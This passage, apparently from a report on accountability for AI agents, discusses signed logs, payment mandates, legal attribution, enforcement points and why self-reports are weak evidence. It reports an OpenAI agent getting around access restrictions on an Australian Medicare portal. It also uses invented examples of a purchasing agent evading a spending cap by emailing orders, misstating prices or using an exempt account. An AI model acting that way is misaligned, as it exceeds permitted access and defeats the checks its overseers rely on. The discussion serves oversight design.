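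If D covers orders but not web pages, the record will contain the order for forty chairs but not the sentence on a web page that may have prompted it. Whoever chooses D therefore decides which explanations an investigator can later test. Keita and Homan also require completeness, meaning that no designated action can take effect without an entry in the record.

Several agents may work at once, so the events in a session may not form a single sequence. If two sub-agents send orders at the same moment, the record may not show which came first, but it does show which agent sent each order, because every entry names the agent. The entry for starting a sub-agent also names the sub-agent it created, so a verifier can rebuild the tree of agents and would notice if someone had moved an order from one branch to another.

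K-Veritas, the authors' own software, implements the definition. A recording component sits where each agent calls its tools and commits an entry before the action takes effect. As in their scheme for experiments, a separate service does the signing, here at the start and end of the session. The service receives only hashes of the contents, so its signature can confirm that a product page is the one the sub-agent read, but someone still has to keep the page itself in case the company deletes it.

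Even if the record proved beyond doubt that the sub-agent ordered desks for €7,200, the supplier would still need the delegation chain to find out whether the sub-agent was allowed to place the order.

### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol applies these ideas to shopping. Google announced it in September 2025 with more than sixty payment and technology companies, as an open specification with sample code. Its first version uses three kinds of signed document, called mandates.

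If a person is present at the checkout, the seller prepares and signs the basket, for example forty chairs at €4,800 with the refund terms. The buyer reviews it and signs it too, typically with a key stored in the hardware of a phone or laptop, which creates a cart mandate. If nobody will be present when the agent buys, the buyer signs an intent mandate in advance. It describes what the agent may buy, how it may pay and when the permission expires, and it includes the agent's plain-language restatement of what it understood the buyer to want. A payment mandate then goes to the card network and the buyer's bank to show that an agent took part and whether a person was present.

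The cart mandate comes closest to proving intent, because the buyer signs for the specific result. A manager who wanted ten chairs can notice the forty before he signs. The intent mandate is more like a link in a delegation chain. With a limit of €5,000, it would exclude the desks at €7,200, but it would exclude the extra thirty chairs only if the restatement included a number. A seller that is uneasy about relying on an intent mandate can ask for the buyer to return and confirm the specific basket.

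Both mandates depend on a person having used the key. At the conference covered by Biometric Update, Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the face-verification company iProov, said that passkeys and passwords cannot show whether a human or the agent gave an approval. His company, which has a commercial interest in the matter, has released open-source software that checks for a live face instead. A live face is better evidence that a person was present, although someone can look into a camera as absent-mindedly as they click a button.

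The mandates are evidence, but they do not determine who bears a loss. At the same conference, Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, said that protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulation. Those rules may not protect a company that pays its suppliers by bank transfer, in which case the company would have to rely on general contract law.

### How the law attributes an agent's acts

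In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) settles part of the question. This model statute of 1999 is now law in every state except New York. Section 14 allows electronic agents to form a contract with each other even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. The company therefore cannot avoid being bound by the order for chairs merely because nobody there read it.

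Section 9, not section 14, governs whose act the order was. It attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. The supplier can prove this in any manner, including by showing how effective the security procedure was. The signature and the delegation chain are therefore evidence, and the company can produce its own.

The official comments on the act call an electronic agent a tool and say that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. This favours the supplier of the €7,200 desks, which never saw the chain. The company could answer that a human buyer who exceeded a €5,000 limit would not automatically bind it, and that software should not bind it more easily than an employee would. It could add that the comments describe a program acting within the parameters of its programming, and that nobody programmed a language model to order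 twelve desks. The supplier's best reply is that it had even less control over the model than the company, which chose the agent, set the limit and could have tested whether the limit worked.

Under UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies between them. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, which would normally be the purchasing company and not the vendor that runs the software for it. However, the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

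A supplier that has read the chain knows that the company does not expect an order for €7,200, which satisfies the part of the test about the supplier's knowledge. The company still has to show that it could not reasonably have expected its agent to exceed the limit. This may be difficult if the vendor's documentation warns that the agent sometimes ignores instructions. The model law also has no force until a country enacts it.

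Courts have had few chances to apply such rules to language models, but a small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), dealt with a chatbot's statement. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that he could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He bought tickets and applied, but the airline refused. Its policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel.

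Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal read this as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

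The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerns a misleading statement, not the formation of a contract. Moffatt's case was also easier to prove than the chair supplier's might be. He had kept a screenshot of the conversation, and the parties disputed who was responsible for the chatbot's answer, not whether the chatbot had given it.

### An agent that signed nothing

An injured party can use these rules only if it knows whose software it dealt with. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching government spending on medicines when it ran into access restrictions on an Australian Medicare portal. According to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, it got around them and opened files that were not public. Services Australia, the agency responsible, received notice twelve weeks later, on 10 September.

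The article mentions no earlier detection by the agency, so identifying who was responsible appears to have depended on OpenAI coming forward. Unlike the supplier of the chairs, Services Australia had no signed order or delegation chain to take to a court. A website's records usually contain the network address and time of each request. These may lead to a cloud provider but seldom identify the customer whose agent was running there. Even after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, publicly disclosed an intrusion in July, OpenAI took four more days to connect the attack to its own agents.

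*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity system for agents in China that traces an action to a person in two steps. A signature links the action to an agent, and identity credentials link the agent to its principal. The paper acknowledges that if an agent causes harm without presenting a credential or signing anything, investigators have to rely on conventional evidence.

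A portal could refuse every request that lacks an agent's signature, but human visitors do not sign their requests either, so the portal would have to tell agents from people. An agent that can get around an access restriction might also get around that check by posing as a person. The *Infosecurity Magazine* article recommends that organisations give each agent a unique identity and a named owner, and keep linked records of its permissions and actions. Such records would have helped OpenAI reconstruct what happened on 18 June, but would not have helped Services Australia until OpenAI chose to share them.

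## What a claim to have enforced a policy asserts

The regulator could not answer its question about the spending cap from records that tie each action to an agent. Suppose the purchasing company tells the regulator that it enforced version 3 of its policy, with its supplier list and €5,000 cap, on every order from January to March. This statement combines six claims, and each can be false while the other five are true. The failures below are invented, but all are consistent with the log the regulator already has.

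| The company claims that | How the claim could be false | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 was in force throughout | Until 14 January the enforcement point still ran version 2, and the agent bought paper for €900 from a supplier that version 3 no longer approves | "€900, allowed" |
| Every order passed the enforcement point | The enforcement point checks only the order form, and the agent asks a supplier by email for twelve desks at €7,200 | None |
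| The check used true inputs | The agent enters the price of one desk instead of the price of twelve | "€600, allowed" |
| The ordering software obeyed the decision | The enforcement point refuses a printer for €7,200, but its answer arrives late and the ordering software treats silence as permission | "€7,200, blocked" |
| Nobody was exempt | A setting on the finance director's account turns off both the check and the logging, and the agent uses that account to order furniture for €12,000 | None |
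| No order fell outside the system | A branch office runs its own purchasing agent, which head office has never heard of | None |

Three of these failures leave no entry, so reading the log cannot reveal them. The other three leave entries that look normal. The supplier's invoice would show that the €600 entry is wrong. A delivery note would reveal the printer order, which the log cannot do because "blocked" records only the enforcement point's decision, not what the ordering software did next. Recording the policy version in each entry would reveal the problem with the paper order, if the software records the version it ran, not the one it was supposed to run.

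Enforcement also differs from compliance. If someone had switched the check off in January and the agent had never tried to exceed the cap, no order would have broken the policy. But the company's claim to have enforced the policy would still be false, and the regulator would have little reason to expect the same result in April.

### A claim about every order

Let A be the set of all orders that the policy covers, including those the agent attempted without success. Let H(a) mean that the policy held for order a: either the order complied with the version in force, or it never went out. The company claims that

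for every a in A, H(a)

Let L be the set of orders in the log. If all the entries are accurate, the log shows that

for every a in L, H(a)

The two statements are equivalent only if every order in A that could have broken the policy is also in L. If the unlogged order for €7,200 went through, L contains 640 orders and A contains 641.

The company can also make its claim easier to satisfy by choosing a smaller A. A claim about "every order placed through the purchasing system" excludes the emailed request for desks and everything the branch office bought, so it could be true and still mislead a regulator who took it to cover all of the company's orders.

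A claim about every order is harder to prove than a claim that one order for chairs exists. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the same asymmetry in what states can prove to each other. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to show that it lacks one, it may have to supply a lot of varied evidence. It can describe one research team's work in detail, but it will struggle to prove that no other team exists.

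The report identifies three ways inspectors cope. They start from the sites and activities a state has declared, because a declaration is specific enough to check. They look separately for omissions and inconsistencies. They also use any input whose total quantity they know, such as computing power, because whatever the declared activities account for is unavailable for undeclared ones.

Payments could serve that purpose for the purchasing company. If its bank statements show payments of €412,000 for the quarter's office goods, and the allowed orders in the log add up to €404,000, the unexplained €8,000 leaves room for at most one other order above €5,000. The calculation fails if the company has an undisclosed bank account or a supplier has not yet sent its invoice. Harack and colleagues make a similar reservation about secretly produced computer chips.

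### What an enforcement point has to be

The classical requirements for an enforcement point come from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The danger was a hostile user with legitimate access. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

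Anderson used these requirements to show why GCOS III, a commercial system of the time, was insecure. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not run every time. The system would still have failed the requirements if the operating system itself were counted as the checking mechanism. It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and testers had broken into it several times, which showed that it could be tampered with.

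His treatment of exemptions is relevant to the finance director's account. If the check does not apply to some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The company would therefore have to vouch for everything that can use the director's account, including the agent. A language model is far too large and unpredictable to verify in this sense. The rule that compares a price with €5,000 takes a few lines of code and could easily meet the requirement.

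Even a perfect reference monitor would not settle all six claims. Anderson assumes that other measures correctly identify the users, protect the building and the communication lines, and keep the hardware working. The monitor also cannot determine that €600 is the price of one desk, or that a branch office has its own agent.

A reference monitor protects the owner of a computer from its users, but a regulator has to consider that the owner may be dishonest. Even if the agent cannot alter a mechanism, the company may be able to replace it quickly. Anderson considered dishonest builders, and wanted vetted staff to write the security functions in a secure environment. The Air Force could insist on that for its own computers, but a regulator seldom chooses a company's programmers.

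The US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, published in the 1980s, dealt with part of this problem. A secure system had to contain mechanisms that others could evaluate independently, and it had to protect those mechanisms continuously against tampering and unauthorised changes. Under such a rule, the purchasing company would have to let an evaluator examine the code for its check, rather than merely describe the check to the regulator. The evaluator would then know what the code does when it runs, but proving that the company ran it in February would require other methods.

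### An exemption in the code: FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, let customers trade with borrowed assets if they deposited collateral. It advertised an automatic "risk engine" that limited the danger. FTX told a US regulator that the software recalculated each customer's position every 30 seconds and, if the collateral fell below the required level, sold the customer's assets until the remaining collateral was sufficient. According to Cyprus Mail's *How a secret software change allowed FTX to use client money* (2022), FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, assured Congress in May 2022 that the software was "safe, tested and conservative".

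In December 2022 two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), sued him. The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) alleges that around May 2020 he ordered an exemption from automatic liquidation for Alameda Research, a hedge fund of which he owned 90 per cent. No other customer had one. But in July 2022 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that nobody had privileged access.

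The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) alleges that FTX wrote the exemption into its code, along with an "allow negative flag" that let Alameda trade without enough funds in its account. It also alleges that FTX raised Alameda's borrowing limit to tens of billions of dollars, and that Alameda's orders went through faster than other customers' because the software did not need to check Alameda's balance.

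If these allegations are right, the policy may have worked as advertised for everyone else. Thousands of customers could have testified truthfully that the risk engine had sold their assets on time. A random sample of accounts would probably have missed the exception too. On an exchange with a million accounts, a sample of 1,000 has a 0.1 per cent chance of including a single exempt account. Checking the accounts with the largest debts would be a much better test, but the CFTC alleges that FTX executives moved about $8 billion of Alameda's liabilities to an account that did not carry Alameda's name and had the same exemptions.

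Anyone who read the code looking for the exemption could have found it. In an amended complaint eight days later, the CFTC (2022) named Gary Wang, a co-founder of FTX, among the executives who created these features. The people best placed to correct the public claim therefore worked for the company that made it.

The risk engine's inputs were also wrong, so removing the exemption would not have been enough. The SEC alleges that FTX valued Alameda's collateral at current trading prices, although much of it was tokens that FTX and Bankman-Fried had issued. FTX and Alameda together owned most of these tokens, so selling Alameda's holdings would have driven the price down. Even if the risk engine had liquidated the account, the sale would not have covered the debt.

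### Rules that an enforcement point can and cannot enforce

FTX could have applied its liquidation rule to Alameda, but other policies cannot be enforced by watching a program and blocking its actions. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce if it observes a program step by step and stops it just before a violation.

Let σ be a possible history of the program's steps, finite or infinite, and let σ[..i] be its first i steps. A mechanism of this kind can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

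1. The policy accepts or rejects each history on its own, without reference to other possible histories.
2. If the policy rejects σ, it already rejects σ[..i] for some finite i.
3. If the policy rejects a partial history, it rejects every continuation of that history.

The first condition is needed because the mechanism can detect only what the program actually does. The second ensures that there is a definite moment to intervene. The third is needed because the mechanism has no information about future steps, so it cannot allow a violation on the chance that a later step will repair it. Computer scientists call a policy that meets all three conditions a safety property, which roughly means that some specified bad thing never happens.

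"Never send an order above €5,000" is a safety property. "Never order more than €5,000 from one supplier in a day" is also one, as long as the enforcement point keeps a record of earlier orders. Unlike the per-order limit, the daily limit would stop the agent from splitting the order for twelve desks into two smaller orders.

The company might also want a policy that no supplier can work out the company's budget from its orders. That policy fails the first condition. Whether an order for forty chairs reveals anything about the budget depends on what the agent would have ordered with a larger or smaller budget, and those alternative orders never reach the enforcement point.

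"Every supplier eventually gets paid" fails the second condition, because a supplier who has gone unpaid for any number of days could still be paid later. Schneider gives a related example from online commerce. A mechanism can prevent a seller that has taken a customer's money from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot guarantee the service, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

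Adding a deadline to a policy creates a definite moment of violation but does not make the policy enforceable. If the policy is to pay every invoice within 30 days, the enforcement point can detect the end of the thirtieth day but cannot prevent it. Schneider noticed this exception, which makes his conditions for enforceability necessary but not sufficient. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) later made the conditions exact by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from actions that it can only observe. A mechanism can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can block the login, but it cannot enforce delivery within three time units of a request, because the violation occurs when time passes.

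Basin and colleagues mention more powerful designs that can also insert actions. An enforcement point that could pay an unpaid invoice on day 29 would meet the deadline, provided the account held enough money. If its enforcement point cannot do this, a company that claims to have "enforced" its payment deadline can mean only that it paid on time or that it noticed when it did not. Its payment records may support that claim, but inspecting its enforcement point will not.

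A company can also enforce a stricter policy than the one it wants. In a variation on one of Schneider's examples, it might protect its budget by forbidding the agent to send any message to a supplier after opening the budget file. This policy is a safety property, but it also blocks harmless messages, such as a question about delivery times. Basin and colleagues require a good mechanism to be sound, meaning it stops every violation, and transparent, meaning it stops nothing else. A mechanism that blocked every order would be sound, but the company would have no use for it.

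The substitute protects the budget only if every history that satisfies it also satisfies the original policy. That is doubtful here, because a manager might mention the budget when giving the agent its task. The agent would then know the figure without opening the file. The company could truthfully claim that it enforced the rule about the file, but not that it kept its budget secret.

### Rules with no agreed test

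Anyone who sees an order for €7,200 will agree that it exceeds €5,000. Suppose the company's agent also answers employees' questions about the products it buys, under a policy of giving no harmful advice. An employee asks whether two cleaning products can share a cupboard, and the agent says yes. One safety officer considers the answer harmful because the products release a toxic gas if they mix, while another considers it acceptable because both bottles are sealed. The officers can read the same complete log and still disagree about whether the agent broke the policy.

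To automate the check, the company might use a classifier, a program trained on examples that gives each answer x a score s(x) for how likely it is to be harmful. The enforcement point blocks the answer if the score reaches a threshold θ. If h(x) means that x is harmful, the company wants to claim that

for every answer x that it released, not h(x)

but the most that its enforcement point can establish is that

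for every answer x that it released, s(x) < θ

An outsider could check the second statement by running the same classifier on the same answers. That statement supports the first only if a low score guarantees that an answer is harmless, and a classifier trained on examples can't guarantee that. Suppose the agent drafts 10,000 answers, a panel of experts would judge 50 of them harmful, and the classifier catches 45. The company then releases five harmful answers, all scored below the threshold. A different panel might judge 30 or 80 answers harmful, so the classifier's error rate also depends on the panel.

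The company also chooses the threshold. If it raises θ from 0.5 to 0.9, the enforcement point blocks fewer answers, and the company can still say that everything it released passed the check. Such a claim means little unless the company names the classifier, its version and the threshold, and gives an error rate measured on answers that people have judged separately.

Schneider discusses how hard it is to match a formal rule to an informal requirement. A rule against sending messages, for instance, works only if its definition of "send" includes every way the program can send one. He recommends deriving consequences from the formal rule, or trying it on particular cases, and looking for results that conflict with the requirement. This works well for the spending cap, since a test with an emailed order would quickly show that the rule covers only the order form. It helps less with harmful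 advice, because the two safety officers would disagree about which results are errors.

A narrower rule would reduce the disagreement. The company could forbid the agent to recommend storing two products together if the safety data sheet of either one warns against it. An outsider could check each answer against the sheets, but the rule would not cover bad advice about lifting a heavy printer. The spending cap is also too narrow if its purpose is to prevent waste, because an order of forty chairs for €4,800 is within the limit even if the office needed only ten.

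## Why a party's own report is weak evidence

Even when a rule is as clear as the spending cap, everything the regulator knows about the company's orders comes from the company. Four premises explain why that is a poor basis for believing the report:

1. The company gains if the regulator believes it, because it avoids a fine and the cost of repairing the check.
2. The company controls the records behind the report and can change them or leave things out.
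3. If the report is false, outsiders are unlikely to find out.
4. A fault that stops the check from working can also make the report wrong, without anyone at the company noticing.

The first three premises explain why a company might claim that its cap worked when it knows the cap failed. The fourth applies to honest companies too. A manager who reads "blocked" beside a printer order that went out anyway will report in good faith that the cap worked. The regulator would therefore receive much the same report whether or not the company enforced its policy.

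A self-report can still be evidence, although *The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest*, a blog post by The Unattested Agent, argues that it is only a claim. If the company reported that its check had failed for three weeks in February, the regulator would have good reason to believe it, because few companies would invent such a failure. Even a favourable report is some evidence, as long as companies that enforce their policies are at least slightly more likely to send one than companies that don't.

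### How far a report should change the regulator's mind

Bayes' rule determines how much new evidence should change a belief. Let E mean that the company enforced its policy, and R that it reported having done so. In terms of odds, the rule is

Pr(E | R) / Pr(not E | R) = [Pr(E) / Pr(not E)] × [Pr(R | E) / Pr(R | not E)]

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often enforcing and non-enforcing companies send such a report. The regulator multiplies its earlier odds by this ratio to get its new odds. If both kinds of company send the report equally often, the ratio is 1 and the report does not change the odds.

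Suppose the regulator's experience with similar companies suggests an 80 per cent chance that this one enforced its cap, which means odds of 4 to 1. Of every 100 companies that enforce their caps, 99 send the report and one misses the deadline. Of every 100 that don't, 60 have a fault they haven't noticed, and all 60 send the report. The other 40 know that the cap failed, but 30 of them claim that it worked and only ten say nothing. These figures are invented, but they show how the premises affect the result. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1, so

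4 × 1.1 = 4.4, and 4.4 / (1 + 4.4) ≈ 0.815

The report raises the regulator's confidence from 80 per cent to about 81.5 per cent.

Now suppose the regulator gets the company's payment records directly from its bank and looks for office purchases above €5,000. Of the companies that enforce their caps, 95 per cent pass this check. The rest fail it for innocent reasons, such as a single payment that covers two permitted orders. Of the companies that don't enforce, 10 per cent pass, perhaps because they paid for the large orders from an account the regulator doesn't know about. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, so

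4 × 9.5 = 38, and 38 / (1 + 38) ≈ 0.974

A failed check has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.90, so it would lower the regulator's confidence to about 18 per cent.

Asking for more reports is a poor substitute for the bank records, because reports after the first add very little. Twelve monthly reports, each with a ratio of 1.1, would give a combined ratio of 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1 and raise confidence to about 93 per cent only if the errors in different reports were unrelated. But a company with an unnoticed fault in January will probably have the same fault in June and will send the same report each month.

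### A check that relies on the company's log

An inspector who examines the company's log instead of its bank records may be just as careful and still learn much less. If the log omits the forbidden orders, the inspector sees only permitted ones, and the company passes as easily as one that enforced its cap. Let q be the share of non-enforcing companies whose logs hide the failure in this way. Then

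Pr(pass | not E) = 0.10 × (1 − q) + 0.95 × q

| Non-enforcing companies whose logs hide the failure | Non-enforcing companies that pass | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9.5 | 0.974 |
| Half | 52.5% | 1.81 | 0.879 |
| Nine in ten | 86.5% | 1.10 | 0.815 |
| All | 95% | 1 | 0.800 |

When nine in ten such logs hide the failure, passing the inspection is no better evidence than the company's own report.

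Storing the log more securely does not change q if the system recorded entries wrongly or left them out. *The Unattested Agent* makes this point about companies that copy their agents' logs to a central security system and then treat them as reliable. The copy may be safe from later changes, but the company's own software produced the original. Aaraj (2026), in *AI agents need proof, not promises*, also describes agents' logs as often partial, scattered or impossible to validate on their own. She heads a research institute in this field, so she stands to benefit from demand for better evidence.

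An audit is also weaker evidence the more it relies on information from the company being audited. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of companies that develop the most capable AI systems. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company. At the highest, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything significant. Brundage and colleagues judge that current practice reaches only the lowest level and that the top two are not yet feasible.

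### Horizon

Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting software, shows how a fault can produce both a false event and the evidence for it. The Post Office introduced it in 1999 in branches run by subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed. The software calculated how much money each branch should have, and if a branch had less, the Post Office could accuse the subpostmaster of taking the difference.

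Suppose Horizon showed that a branch should have £30,000 and the subpostmaster counted £25,000. She might have stolen £5,000, or a bug might have made Horizon's figure £5,000 too high. The record would look the same in either case, so a court could not use it to tell which had happened.

According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Post Office knew that Horizon had bugs that a subpostmaster would not notice, but did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. More than 700 subpostmasters were wrongly convicted between 2000 and 2015. A group of them proved in court in 2019 that the system was unreliable, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

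Like the Post Office, the purchasing company controls the evidence it relies on and stands to gain if others believe it. The company uses its log to defend itself, though, while the Post Office used its record to accuse other people. Subpostmasters had a further disadvantage because English law helped the Post Office prove its case.

### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, anyone using a computer's output as evidence in an English criminal court had to satisfy section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the statement inaccurate. It also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

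The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal this section without replacing it. Since 2000, courts have instead presumed that a computer was working correctly. If the defence shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution has to prove that it worked. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for the change during the Law Commission's consultation. It also cites the barrister Paul Marshall, who traces the reform to the mistaken beliefs that most computer errors are visible to the operator and that most result from what the operator typed in.

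A defendant's failure to rebut the presumption is weak evidence that the computer worked. Suppose a court thinks a branch's figures are 80 per cent likely to be right, and that if they are wrong, the defendant has a 5 per cent chance of finding proof. If she finds none, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.95, so the court's confidence should rise only to about 81 per cent. Probable Futures, a group of academics who answered the government's call for evidence, argue that defendants can hardly be expected to explain how an algorithm works when even a software expert may find it difficult.

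The government opened that call for evidence in January 2025. The Ministry of Justice's accompanying announcement, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, blamed the Post Office cases on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It added that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court, and that lying in court is already a crime. These points are fair, but a party that has to show that its software works must at least look at its own error records, which it may never have to do under the presumption.

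The ministry warned that having to prove that every device works could also delay cases, because many prosecutions for driving offences, fraud and sexual offences depend on computer evidence. It therefore suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as the figures from an accounting program, and leaving out material that a device merely records, such as emails and photographs. If prosecutors used the purchasing agent's records, the reform would probably cover the entry "blocked" but not the agent's email asking a supplier for twelve desks.

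Members of the House of Lords tried to move faster, and in February 2026 they debated an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have removed the presumption. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), prosecutors would instead have had to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. Parallel Parliament also records that when a revised version came up in March, the Conservative Lord Keen said the need to remove the presumption was now clear and complained that the call for evidence had closed almost a year earlier.

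According to Westminster Brief's record of the debate, Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, said he understood that the minister wanted to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He quoted a letter from her that described stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, and remarked that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt. Baroness Chakrabarti then withdrew the amendment, saying that the detail of the new rules and of the guidance to prosecutors would matter. The bill became law on 29 April 2026 (Westminster Brief, *Victims and Courts Act 2026*, 2026) and left reform of the presumption to the rules and guidance.

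### Penalties and reputation

A defender of self-reports can object that the third premise considers only how likely discovery is, and ignores how much it would cost. A company that knows its cap failed may lose more by lying than by admitting the failure. Let G be what it gains from a false report, p the chance that someone proves the report false, F the penalty and B the value of the business it would then lose. Lying pays only if

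G > p × (F + B)

Suppose a false report saves the company €100,000, but discovery would bring a €1 million fine and the loss of business worth €500,000. Lying pays if the chance of discovery is below about 6.7 per cent. The objection is therefore serious, because a large enough penalty can deter a company even when discovery is fairly unlikely.

However, penalties deter only people who know that the report is false. In the earlier example, 40 of every 100 non-enforcing companies knew. If penalties persuaded all 40 to stop claiming that the cap worked, the other 60 would still send the report. The likelihood ratio would rise from 1.1 to 0.99 / 0.60 = 1.65, and the report would raise the regulator's confidence to about 87 per cent. That is a worthwhile improvement, but checking the bank records raised it to 97 per cent.

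Penalties also fail to deter some of the people who do know. If the regulators' allegations about FTX are right, Sam Bankman-Fried assured Congress that the exchange's risk engine was safe even though he had ordered an exemption from it. He might have expected nobody to find out, or he might have thought that admitting the truth would ruin the company anyway, which would make G in the formula very large.

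Reputation adds to the deterrent when customers can see what they are paying for. A supplier that delivers broken chairs soon loses business. But an ordinary customer cannot see whether a company enforces its spending cap, so the company's reputation depends mostly on other things, such as whether it pays on time.

A company that has vouched for its system may have a reputational reason to hide a fault. The Post Office maintained for years that Horizon was robust, and each conviction of a subpostmaster made it more damaging to admit otherwise. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame.

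By 30 September 2026, more than 26 years after the first prosecutions, claimants had received about £1.73 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The state bore much of this cost, which came too late to influence the early prosecutions.

### Separate departments

The second premise treats the company as a single actor, but many companies divide the work so that no one person controls everything, a practice accountants call separation of duties. The purchasing department might run the agent while the finance department approves payments and a compliance officer writes the report to the regulator. An employee who wanted to hide the purchase of the desks at €7,200 would then need help from the others.

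Such a division is useful against dishonest employees and can also uncover unintended faults. Suppose finance compares the log with the company's payments and finds half of the 60 unnoticed faults in the earlier example. Now 70 of every 100 non-enforcing companies know about their failure. If three in four of those still claim that the cap worked, as before, 82.5 per cent of non-enforcing companies make that report. The regulator's confidence after receiving it is only about 83 per cent, because most companies that discover the fault conceal it.

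Separation of duties works much better with penalties. If penalties stopped every company that knew of a failure from claiming that its cap worked, the only false reports would come from the 30 with undiscovered faults. The likelihood ratio would be 0.99 / 0.30 = 3.3, and the report would raise the regulator's confidence to 93 per cent. This best case for relying on self-reports requires both a capable finance department and penalties that deter everyone.

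The departments also work for the same company. If its directors want to hide a failure, they can order finance to approve the payment and compliance not to report it. They can also get rid of anyone who objects. Computer Weekly reports that in 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight, an independent firm that had been investigating Horizon. An outside auditor that depends on the company for fees is under similar pressure.

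The Unattested Agent adds that agents weaken a safeguard that companies used to have without setting it up. An employee who places an order leaves traces in several systems, such as door records, emails and network logs, and seldom controls all of them. An agent may do everything through one platform, which also writes the log. This is a good argument about records inside the company, but purchases still leave traces with suppliers and banks.

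### When silence is bad news

Economists have a more optimistic result about what companies reveal voluntarily. Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed that a seller with private information may disclose it even when not required to, because buyers treat silence as a sign of bad news.

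Suppose five vendors run purchasing agents for other companies. Their enforcement points block 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of forbidden orders. Each vendor knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost, and customers pay more for a higher figure. If nobody discloses anything, customers assume the average, 80 per cent. The vendors with 100 and 90 per cent therefore prove their figures so that they can charge more. The three silent vendors now average 70 per cent, so the vendor with 80 per cent discloses as well. The remaining two average 65 per cent, so the vendor with 70 per cent also discloses. Only the worst vendor remains silent, and customers can work out its figure from its silence.

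In general, any vendor whose figure is above the average among silent vendors gains by disclosing it. This continues until all the vendors still silent have the same, lowest figure.

This result depends on conditions that self-reports often fail to meet. If it applied to enforcement claims, the regulator would have little to worry about, because companies with something good to report would report it, and the regulator could infer that the silent ones had nothing good to report.

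Above all, the result assumes that a vendor can stay silent but cannot lie, so it does not apply to self-reports. If customers had to take each vendor's word, the vendor with 60 per cent could claim 100 per cent, and so could every other vendor. Customers would then go back to assuming 80 per cent.

Disclosure must also be cheap. Suppose proving a figure costs a vendor as much as it would gain from a figure 12 points higher. The vendors with 100 and 90 per cent still disclose. For the vendor with 80 per cent, disclosure is worth 68, less than the average of 70 that customers assume if it stays silent. It therefore stays silent along with the two worse vendors, and customers cannot tell the three apart. Confidentiality may also give a company good reason not to publish. Brundage and colleagues point out that many details about the safety and security of advanced AI systems are legitimately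 confidential.

Finally, customers must know that the vendor has the information and notice when the vendor withholds it. A vendor that has never measured how many forbidden orders it blocks has nothing to disclose. If customers can't tell this vendor from one that is hiding a poor result, they can't treat silence as proof of a poor result. Customers who never think to ask for the figure won't conclude anything from its absence.

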